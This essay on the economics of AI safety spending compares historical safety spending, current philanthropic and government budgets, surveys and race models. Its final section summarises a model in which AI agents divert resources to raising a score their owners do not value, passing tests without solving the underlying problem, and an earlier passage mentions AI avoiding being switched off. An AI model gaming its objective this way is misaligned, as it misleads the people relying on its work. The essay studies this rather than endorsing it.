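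Some rich countries have cleaned up local pollution, and the United States did so for a modest share of its income. Combined emissions of six common air pollutants fell by more than three-quarters between 1970 and 2020, according to the Environmental Protection Agency, while the economy nearly quadrupled. Official estimates show that the country spent roughly 2 percent of GDP on pollution control of all kinds in the early 1990s, a somewhat larger share than in the early 1970s. The government's main data series on this spending ends in 1994, so the later trend is unclear.

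In Stokey's model, a society that gave up only 2 percent of its output could have achieved this only if β were well over 100, rather than 2 as in the example. More likely, new technology made clean production cheaper, so that a small share of income paid for a large improvement. Of the four records, this is the best evidence that the burden of safety can stay small while safety improves a great deal.

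The measured share probably leaves out some costs, such as products that firms never made because of the rules. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites a study by Singla that documents a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental regulations. Clancy sees this and the growing share of research spending that goes to health as two of several signs that rich countries have been shifting toward safety for decades, though he describes the evidence as correlational. Voters who supported stricter rules as they grew richer were presumably willing to pay more for safety, but they may also have been responding to new knowledge about how smog and lead harm people.

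### Covid-19

Jones opens his 2025 paper on AI spending with the pandemic. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, people in the United States limited their economic activity, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Jones suggests that a comparable effort to reduce AI risk could be worthwhile, because many experts think the danger is at least as high. He also says the analogy has many limitations and that there is little sense in which 4 percent was the best amount.

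People might have been willing to give up far more. Robert Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow estimated in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) that society would pay 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic, if it would otherwise kill 0.44 percent of the population. That figure follows if each victim loses about 14.5 years of life and each of those years is worth six years of consumption:

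0.0044 × 14.5 × 6 = 0.38

The expected loss of life is thus worth 38 percent of a year's consumption at the rate people would accept for a small payment. A large payment taken out of a single year hurts more per dollar, because people have to give up things they value more and more. With θ = 2, the most they would pay is 1 − 1/1.38, or 28 percent of that year's consumption. The same calculation for a risk of 0.3 percent gives 21 percent.

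These percentages aren't comparable to the actual loss of 4 percent of GDP. The 28 percent is the most people would pay to avoid the pandemic completely, whereas they lost the 4 percent and the pandemic still killed 1.3 million Americans. The 0.3 percent is therefore the risk that remained after they had made the sacrifice. The sacrifice reduced deaths, but neither the 4 percent nor the 0.3 percent measures that reduction. A loss of 4 percent of GDP is about $3,400 a person. If the response prevented as many deaths as occurred, it cost about $1.1 million per life saved, or $3.4 million if it prevented a third as many.

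Both amounts are below the values usually placed on a life, even after adjusting for the victims' ages. The OECD describes a study that adjusted for age in three ways and got average values of $4.5 million, $8.3 million and $10.6 million for American Covid deaths. At those values, the sacrifice was worth making, and a larger one might have been too if it had saved more lives at a similar cost per life.

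Much of the economic sacrifice in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic seems to have been voluntary. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), used mobile-phone records to compare visits to businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Customer traffic fell by 60 percent, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. People began staying away before the orders came into force, and more stayed away where more people had died of the disease.

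However, visits to shops are not the same as GDP, and the 4 percent also includes output lost to illness, broken supply chains and falling demand from abroad, which nobody chose as a safety measure. The people who chose to be careful also didn't always bear the loss. A diner who stayed home to avoid infection saved the price of a meal, while the waiter lost a job. The 4 percent is therefore a rough upper limit on what Americans deliberately gave up for safety during the pandemic, and a poor guide to what each of them would have agreed to pay.

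We cannot tell from a single pandemic whether the share of income spent on safety rises with income. But pandemic safety measures differ in how their costs change as people get richer. Keeping people apart stops them from producing and consuming, so it costs roughly the same fraction of income however rich they are, whereas the cost of inventing a vaccine is closer to a fixed sum.

### Harms that people could see and learn from

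In all these cases, people could learn from past deaths. Hall and Jones could estimate medicine's effects from fifty years of death rates. The Taiwanese estimates hardly change if workers are assumed to judge each industry's danger by its death rates in the previous two years. Regulators could see whether a new emissions rule made the air cleaner, and during the pandemic people adjusted their behaviour to the local death count. Humanity has no past extinctions from which to calculate how much a safety measure reduces extinction risk.

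People also kept much of the benefit of their own spending. A patient who pays for treatment may live longer, and a worker who accepts lower pay for a safer job faces less danger. But someone who gives money to prevent extinction barely changes their own chance of survival. Carbon dioxide is therefore a closer precedent than smog or heart disease, though it is also the least encouraging of the three.

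Familiar and visible dangers may also attract more money than their size warrants. The OECD reports that surveys during the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s produced unusually high values of life, which the researchers attributed to public alarm. In its own analysis, the OECD finds no such effect for Covid-19. If alarm does raise willingness to pay, people could spend too little on a danger that has never killed anyone, however rich they become.

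Finally, most of the evidence concerns very small changes in risk, and economists disagree about how to extend it to large ones. During the Covid-19 debate, James Hammitt argued that the usual value of life overstates what people would pay to remove a substantial risk, because each further payment leaves them with less to spend. Jonathan Colmer replied that large risks could deserve a higher value, since people demand much more to accept a danger than they would pay to escape it. Income limits what the public could pay AI developers to be careful, but not the compensation people might want before agreeing to the risk.

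## Present spending on AI and safety, and surveys of acceptable risk

Five American technology companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment in 2026, much of it for AI. Identifiable spending on AI safety is closer to $1 billion, or about $7 billion if we add a generous guess at what AI laboratories spend internally. So safety spending is between $1 and $9 for every $1,000 of AI investment. In polls, large majorities of Americans favour more safety even if AI progress slows, but the main polls don't measure how much money people would give up for it.

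### AI investment

| Company | Expected capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, which includes xAI | up to $88 billion |

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up these figures from company results and calls with investors. The first four companies account for $740 billion, about 80 percent more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

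$828 billion is about 2.6 percent of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion, although some of the data centres are abroad. As an estimate of AI investment (a), the figure is too high because it covers everything these companies build, including Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets, but it also leaves out researchers' pay and every other company in the world.

Four of the five companies spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. They increasingly cover the difference by borrowing or raising money from investors, so lenders and investors now give up much of the consumption forgone for AI.

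### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest known funder of AI safety outside the laboratories. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

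Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose giving totals about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is uncertain because it includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November. It also includes $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors that has since taken down the page with that target. Some money is also counted twice, since one fund may give through another.

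Even the largest funder's past giving is hard to determine. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists $324 million of grants for 2025. Coefficient Giving's own total for technical safety, security and field-building is $351 million, while Manifund's total is $409 million because Manifund includes a second fund for global catastrophic risks. Manifund also notes that the public database omits some large grants.

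Commitments also exceed current spending because some grants cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three. If all of Coefficient Giving's grants lasted two years and recipients spent them evenly, the grants from 2025 and 2026 would pay for about $675 million of work in 2026, well below the $1 billion headline figure.

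Safety philanthropy has nevertheless grown faster than AI investment. By Manifund's totals, it rose from about $1.40 to $2.50 for every $1,000 of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Coefficient Giving says it is giving more because powerful AI may arrive sooner than it expected and because organisations need time to grow before more donors appear. In the terms of the growth models, it has raised its estimate of the near-term danger while national income has hardly changed, so the increase does not prove that the mitigation share rises with income.

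AI wealth may soon fund safety work more directly. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, and 5% of the donations went to AI safety, the field would gain almost $2 billion a year, about as much as all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. But this money depends on AI companies keeping their value, and a fall in their share prices would shrink the safety budget without necessarily making existing systems less dangerous.

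More money also doesn't buy proportionally more safety. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to budget for more compute and for salaries high enough to attract top researchers. Those researchers could work for AI companies instead, so an investment boom makes them more expensive to hire. This resembles the case where safety takes a fixed share of the workforce and its price rises with incomes. Part of the growth in spending since 2024 may have gone to higher wages for the same kind of work.

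Funders are short of staff too. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. This is a reason to doubt that the field could quickly absorb even a tenth of the sums in Jones's calculations.

### Governments

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the best-funded government body devoted to testing advanced AI. Research plans from DSIT, the British science and technology department, give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that through 2029–30. Under those plans, its budget would shrink relative to AI investment in any year when that investment grew.

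The government changed course in October 2026, when it promised the institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spent it all in one year, that year's budget would triple to £180 million, or roughly $240 million.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its budget at $11 million, with $28 million requested for the 2027 fiscal year. Some of this isn't safety spending, because the centre promotes American AI abroad as well as testing systems for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. The two countries' planned budgets, before the new British money, total about $90 million a year, an amount Amazon spends on capital projects in under four hours.

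Government spending on safety would be higher under a wider definition. The British package also includes £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for defence against cyberattacks, which together are more than twice the new money for the AI Security Institute. Better detection of new diseases would help if someone used AI to design a pathogen, but it would also help against natural outbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The value of these credits depends on the companies' own prices, and providing the service may cost them much less.

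### The laboratories

AI companies probably spend more on safety than governments do, and perhaps more than philanthropists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that much of the data about AI comes from organisations with a stake in its success. However, AI companies rarely publish their safety budgets.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Safety's share of these publications had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI, and risen slightly at DeepMind.

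Readers quickly found problems with Finke's count. He had missed a separate site where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, which may explain part of the decline. A more basic problem is that laboratories keep secret most of their research on making their leading models more powerful but are freer to publish safety work, so a count of publications can make a laboratory look far more devoted to safety than its budget would. The count can have the opposite effect for DeepMind, which publishes a lot of science unrelated to its leading language models. Finke himself describes the link between his measure and what it is meant to track as dubious.

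Safety budgets would be hard to interpret even if companies published them. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something disastrous and easier to sell. Protection against hackers keeps criminals from getting dangerous systems and also protects trade secrets. A company could honestly report spending 2 percent of its research budget on safety if it counted only work it would not have done for profit, or 20 percent if it also counted work it would have done anyway.

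The funding for the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, an industry initiative for outside research, is easier to identify. The fund started in 2023 with a little over $10 million. Manifund reports that it announced no new recipients in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Companies have since committed other resources. For example, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

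### Safety spending as a share

The narrow estimate below counts only the $675 million of work that Coefficient Giving's grants might support in 2026 and the planned budgets of the British and American institutes. The broad estimate includes all the giving on Manifund's list without adjustment, counts the whole British increase in one year, and uses the budget requested for the American centre.

The broad estimate assumes that the laboratories together spend $100 billion a year on research and devote 5 percent of it to safety. The 5 percent is the share of compute devoted to safety in Gan's full-speed scenario.

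| | Narrow estimate | Broad estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $0.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Governments | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Laboratories | not counted | $5 billion |
| Total | $0.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Compared with $828 billion of AI investment | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.002% | 0.02% |

The narrow total is certainly too low, since laboratories spend something on safety. The broad total could be too high or too low, and laboratory spending makes up most of it. If laboratories gave 20 percent of their assumed research budget to safety, the total would be about $22 billion, still under 3 percent of AI investment and 0.07 percent of GDP. The ratio of safety spending to AI investment is also crude because most safety money pays for a year's work, while the $828 billion buys equipment that will last several years.

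All these totals are far below the shares of GDP that Jones's calculations recommend, and below the $100 billion he considers easy to justify. Shulman and Thornley make a more modest proposal of at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over a decade, or $1 billion a year, and philanthropy alone may now be committing more than that. This doesn't fulfill their proposal, because they had particular measures and government money in mind. But the case for spending a first $1 billion a year no longer gives much reason to think that society spends too little.

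Budgets also omit the cost of delay, although it counts toward m. If a developer delays release by a month to finish testing a system that would earn $12 billion a year, it loses $1 billion in sales, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in all of 2026. If several large developers delay or restrict their products for safety, the true mitigation share could be well above the broad estimate. But some delays would have happened anyway, because a company may also wait to fix faults that would annoy customers.

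### What AI researchers expect

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers on extinction, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5 percent. When the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent.

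That makes little logical sense, because losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. Different respondents answered the two versions, and mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. In Jones's model with ten years of payments counted, the difference between the two versions nearly doubles the best mitigation share.

In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), AI specialists gave a median chance of about 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with an excellent record of predicting world events gave about 0.4 percent. Months of exchanging arguments did little to narrow the gap. Under the corrected version of Jones's condition, the specialists' estimate would justify some spending, but the lower estimate would justify none unless people also care about later generations.

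The answer format can matter even more. In an accompanying survey of the public, the typical estimate of extinction risk was several hundred thousand times lower when people were asked for odds of "1 in X", with examples of rare events for comparison, than when they were asked for a percentage. People seem to have no settled number in mind for this risk, and an answer of 5 percent may mean little more than "unlikely, but worth taking seriously".

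Researchers who see a risk from AI don't necessarily want to stop its development. Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace and 38 percent a faster one. About 70 percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, found a similar combination of views more recently, when it surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 70 percent opposed halting research on human-level general AI until there was a way to control it fully. Yet 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing such AI directly. In the budget's terms, most respondents would keep a above zero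 and raise m.

Publishing papers on AI doesn't make someone an expert on its catastrophic risks. In Severin Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This idea is one of the main arguments for expecting humans to lose control of AI.

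### What the public wants

In spring 2025 the polling company Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, so the result is unlikely to reflect a sponsor's wish for a slowdown.

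The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured developing it as fast as possible.

Both questions make caution easy to choose. Gallup combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried about identity theft would have picked the same answer as someone worried about extinction. Neither pollster told respondents what they would lose if AI development slowed. People might answer differently if they had to choose between rules and getting a cancer treatment five years sooner, or between rules and earning $2,000 more a year. Bostrom's argument for an early launch depends on losses like these, so respondents who had never considered them haven't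 rejected his argument.

### Richer and poorer respondents

If richer people have less to gain from growth and more to lose from extinction, they should be warier of AI. Comparisons between countries give this some support. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). In emerging economies, 57 percent were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies.

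But income can't be the whole explanation. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, as were about half of Brazilians, who are much poorer. In South Korea, a rich country, only 16 percent were more concerned.

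Within countries, the pattern is often reversed. Pew found that people with more education, who also tend to earn more, were more likely to be excited about AI. They may expect to use it at work or to own shares in AI companies, whereas a worker with no savings could lose a job and gain little, like the household in *Hedging the Singularity*.

These questions are also about AI in general, and someone can be excited about a translation app but terrified of superintelligence. To test the prediction about income, pollsters would have to ask rich and poor respondents whether they would accept the same extinction risk for the same gain in living standards.

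### From opinions to willingness to pay

A preference for slower progress shows which direction people favor, but measuring willingness to pay also requires a price and a stated reduction in risk. A survey could describe a tax that would lower the chance of AI killing everyone over the next decade from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, and ask whether the respondent would vote for it at a randomly chosen amount, such as $100 or $1,000 a year. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 a person, or $1,000 a year for ten years. Present safety spending is between $2 and $21 a year for each American, based on the estimates above.

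A survey of people with different incomes would test the growth models directly. Suppose people earning $50,000 would pay $600 a year for this programme. People earning $100,000 would then pay $1,200 if willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, or about $2,400 if θ = 2. An answer nearer $900 would fit the lower estimates from studies of the value of life.

Even when survey questions are careful, people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. James Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, compared hypothetical with actual payments in 28 studies and found that the typical hypothetical payment was 35 percent higher. That error is small enough to correct for, at least roughly.

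People's insensitivity to the size of the benefit is harder to correct for. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of Americans what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people treat extinction risk the same way, they might offer as much for a reduction of 0.001 percentage points as for one of 0.1 percentage points. Dividing their answers by the size of the reduction would then give values of life that differ by a factor of 100.

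People's views about extinction also depend on how the outcomes are described. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked participants to compare three outcomes, in which a catastrophe kills nobody, 80 percent of humanity or everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought that the step from 80 percent to everyone was worse than the step from nobody to 80 percent. When the researchers told another group that humanity would have a very long and much better future if it avoided extinction, about three-quarters thought so.

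A survey that doesn't mention the future would mostly measure what people would pay to save those now alive, which is also what Jones's main case counts. A survey that describes a flourishing future would produce larger sums, and economists could reasonably disagree about which question is fairer. Low donations don't settle how much people are willing to pay, because someone who gives nothing might still vote for a tax that everyone has to pay.

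## What changes when rival firms or countries decide

No government can tax the whole world. Growth models avoid this problem by letting a planner choose for everyone. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, for example, the planner gives up more consumption for safety as people get richer. Real governments and companies choose separately. One that holds back may lose to a rival, and that loss does not necessarily shrink as people get richer. One that pays for safety also protects its rivals, but it counts only part of the benefit and so spends too little.

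### Safety that protects everyone

Suppose the earlier hypothetical country, which could halve its extinction risk with a basic safety programme, splits into two or ten equal countries that all face the same risk. One programme still protects everybody, but each country counts only its own people's lives.

| | Total income 100 | Total income 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the basic programme | 2 | 4 |
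| Worth to a planner | 2.4 | 43.2 |
| Worth to one of two countries | 1.2 | 21.6 |
| Worth to one of ten countries | 0.24 | 4.3 |

At an income of 100, the planner buys the basic programme but no separate country would. At 400, even with ten countries, any one of them would buy it if no other did. So growth can raise safety spending without a planner, but not by enough. Ten countries would stop at the basic programme, which costs 1 percent of their joint income, while the planner would also buy the extra programme and spend 3 percent. Each country would also prefer to let another pay, so they might all wait. With logarithmic utility, one of ten countries would value the basic programme at only 1.2 and would not buy it even at an income of 400.

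The problem is much worse for a company. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that is worth about $340 billion to the population of the United States, but only $10 million to a company's 10,000 employees. The company would also lose its profits in a catastrophe, but no plausible profit is large enough to make up the difference.

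When a reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked online whether this problem makes extra safety spending much more valuable than extra growth, Aschenbrenner agreed that it could. He added that a burst of safety spending may have only a temporary effect, whereas in his model even one year of faster growth leaves people permanently richer and more willing to pay for safety.

### A race between two countries

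Free-riding reduces the benefit that each country counts when it decides how much to spend on mitigation. Rivalry can do more damage because it gives each country a reason to take risks it would otherwise refuse.

Suppose two countries both start at today's American level of consumption, with θ = 2. If neither develops AI, nothing changes. If one develops it alone, there is a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. Otherwise its consumption quadruples and its rival's halves. If both develop it, the risk is 10 percent and each has an even chance of winning. The first column below gives one country's expected utility. In the other two columns, both countries start at ten times today's American consumption. In the last column, the winner conquers the loser and leaves it with a fifth of today's American consumption, however rich the loser was before.

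| | Today's income | Ten times richer, loser's consumption halves | Ten times richer, loser is conquered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6.00 | 6.90 | 6.90 |
| Go ahead while the rival holds back | 6.41 | 6.63 | 6.63 |
| Hold back while the rival goes ahead | 4.75 | 6.46 | 1.90 |
| Both go ahead | 5.29 | 6.20 | 4.04 |

At today's income, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going ahead, whatever its rival does, so both go ahead and get 5.29, although they would get 6 if both held back.

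In the second column, the countries are rich enough that they no longer race. Each does better by holding back, whatever the other does, because it no longer values extra consumption enough to risk everyone's lives for it. They reach the same result as a planner would, even though they decide separately.

If losing means conquest, this result holds only in part. A rich country that expects its rival to hold back will also hold back, because that yields 6.90 and going ahead yields 6.63. If it expects its rival to go ahead, it will go ahead too, because that yields 4.04 and holding back yields 1.90. Wealth has removed the temptation to go ahead against a rival that holds back, but not the fear that the rival will go ahead, so the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to hold back.

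*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above the human level.) It argues that people may overestimate the gains from racing and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. The second point matters most in situations like the one in the last column, where a country that races out of fear can cause the race it feared.

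### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, who worked with Thornley on the cost-benefit case for governments, thinks Aschenbrenner's model assumes away nearly all of the problem by having a single planner decide for the whole world. He points out that such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear weapons for fighting wars, yet countries have built large arsenals. The planner would also have prepared for Covid-19 after earlier coronavirus outbreaks, and would spend far more on AI safety and clean energy research than the world does.

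Shulman thinks a world that had solved its problems of conflict and cooperation could have both high consumption and very little existential risk. Otherwise, countries may build dangerous technology however rich they are, because each fears that its rivals will get ahead or conquer it. Politicians also care much more about their own careers and terms in office than about how their country fares, and each voter or donor is only a tiny fraction of the people at risk.

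The history of nuclear weapons supports him. The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, after four decades in which the countries that owned them had become much richer. It is about 12,000 now, but most of the fall came with arms treaties and the end of the Cold War, which changed what the rivals had to fear from each other.

Shulman is right that wealth alone is not enough when losing would be disastrous, but wealth still matters. In the two-country example, trust can stop the race only after the countries get richer.

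*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, tests the wealth argument by putting Jones's model into a race. Two teams choose how many years to use AI, and the one that gets furthest wins. The leader must use enough AI to discourage the follower from overtaking. It can eventually do this because both teams get richer along the way and care less about winning.

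However, the race ends later than a planner would choose. With logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly hazard, a planner would use AI for 40 years, at a 33 percent risk of extinction. Currie assumes that the leader has a head start worth 1.8 years of AI use and that the loser consumes 30 percent less than the winner. The leader then uses AI for about 140 years, at a 75 percent risk. This calculation leaves out the extra growth that the follower would get by overtaking. Including it raises the figures to 239 years and 91 percent.

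With θ = 2, the corrected race lasts 16 years and carries a 15 percent risk, compared with 4.5 years and 4.4 percent for the planner. These results depend heavily on how much the loser would consume. If it would consume 90 percent less than the winner, the race lasts 43 years and the risk is 35 percent. Currie suggests that the consequences of losing might be fairly mild, since Japan's income per head had reached 77 percent of the American level by 1980, 35 years after its defeat. But he also finds it hard to imagine the United States persuading China not to race by promising enough growth for everyone.

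Unequal wealth weakens the effect further. A poorer follower has more to gain from extra consumption, so it races harder, and the leader has to take more risk to stay ahead.

### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

In the two-country example, racing adds to the danger, and rich countries hold back partly for that reason. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race in which even this restraint disappears. Two countries can deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment, π the chance that the system is safe, and D the loss that each country suffers if it isn't. The payoffs are

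leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower suffers the catastrophe too, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels when a country compares them. The country prefers to lead whenever V is more than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs 20 and the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe. The table shows how valuable AGI must be before each kind of decision-maker deploys it.

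| Loss to each country | Country that fears a rival | Country with no rival | Planner for both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 133 | 244 |
| 2,000 | 22 | 244 | 467 |

The planner considers both countries' losses from a catastrophe, while a country with no rival considers only its own. A country that fears a rival disregards both losses. If AGI is worth between 22 and 133, that country goes ahead with it even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it would lose more by letting its rival go first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it gets wider as the catastrophe gets worse.

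The race speeds up if a country thinks that its rival is careless. Deploying first then has another benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (π_self − π_rival)

If a country believes its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 88 percent, the premium is 1,000 × 0.02, or 20. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even an AGI worth nothing to it. Tan finds similar reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run competing AI companies. Each may sincerely believe his company is the safest, though at most one can be right.

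For the same reason, more concern about extinction need not slow the race. As people get richer, they value survival more and D rises. A planner would then wait for a more valuable or safer system. In Tan's race, a higher D changes nothing if the rivals trust each other's safety equally, and makes them hurry if they don't. Tan predicts that a serious but limited AI disaster would not slow the race either, unless it led governments to change the rewards and penalties.

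Safety research still helps. If it raises the chance of a safe system from 90 to 99 percent, the planner's threshold falls from 244 to about 40, while the threshold of the country that fears a rival barely changes. Most deployments that were reckless before would then be worthwhile.

All this assumes that the rival will deploy if the country doesn't. If the rival would also wait, holding back avoids the catastrophe and D counts again. Tan makes this point about nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. He also cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can settle on restraint if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes countries still deciding whether to race, while his describes a race already under way. The cancellation of D therefore fits the last moments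 of a race much better than the years before, when countries can still watch and respond to each other.

### More firms and bigger budgets

Much of the competition is between companies, which have to divide limited resources between reaching AGI first and making it safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. Putting more into safety lowers the chance of doom, but it delays AGI and makes the firm less likely to win. In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put more into speed in total, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

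In the model, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, firms still race, although achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Tan's model has the same logic.

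When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. Below the critical size, the chance that it ends in doom falls because firms spend part of the extra money on safety, but above that size the chance rises.

Suppose a firm in a small market has 100 units and puts 60 into speed and 40 into safety. Given another 50, it might raise these to 80 and 70, becoming both faster and safer. In a crowded market, a firm that started with 80 in speed and 20 in safety might use the same increase to move to 135 and 15. A planner would not cut safety spending just because it had more money. So when growth or an investment boom gives AI companies more resources, the effect on safety depends on how many serious rivals there are. Nobody has measured how many rivals it takes in the real industry before extra resources reduce safety spending.

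A year earlier, Polborn (2025) had reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, players compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that kills them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The later model divides a fixed pool of money among the firms, so each new rival leaves the others with less to spend on safety. The earlier model has no safety budget. Whether more firms mean more danger therefore depends on how each model describes competition.

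In the 2025 model, all players choose the same level of risk even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. If real races work like this, one country or company that still cared more about winning could keep the others taking as much risk as it does, even after most had become rich and cautious.

### Markets that invest too much or too little

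Companies can also invest too much in AI without racing for a single prize. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements study, describes an economy of many small firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents pursue the firm's profits, but they also divert some capacity to raising a score that their owners don't value, such as one for passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the greater the chance of a shared disaster that destroys part of total output.

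Market prices limit the diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable, so the agents have a reason to do more of it. But the risk of disaster increases diversion, because it lowers the profits that agents can expect from useful work without lowering their score. More diversion then raises the risk further.

Private investment can exceed the social optimum because each firm ignores the following three effects of its own investment, which it is too small to notice.

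- More AI capacity in the whole economy raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and leads agents everywhere to divert more.
- A higher risk of disaster gives all agents another reason to divert.
- Extra diversion makes everyone more likely to suffer the disaster.

Under Pinter's conditions, a small cut in AI capacity by all firms together would then make people better off.

The result can reverse when there are two industries. In Pinter's example, one makes software and the other makes devices, and consumers need both. More AI in the device industry produces more devices but also more diversion in that industry. Software becomes scarce by comparison and its price rises, so agents in the software industry do more useful work. If that improvement is large enough, total diversion falls, which means the market was investing too little in AI for making devices. The effect disappears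 if buyers can easily replace software with devices. A tax on AI capacity can therefore help in one industry and do harm in another.

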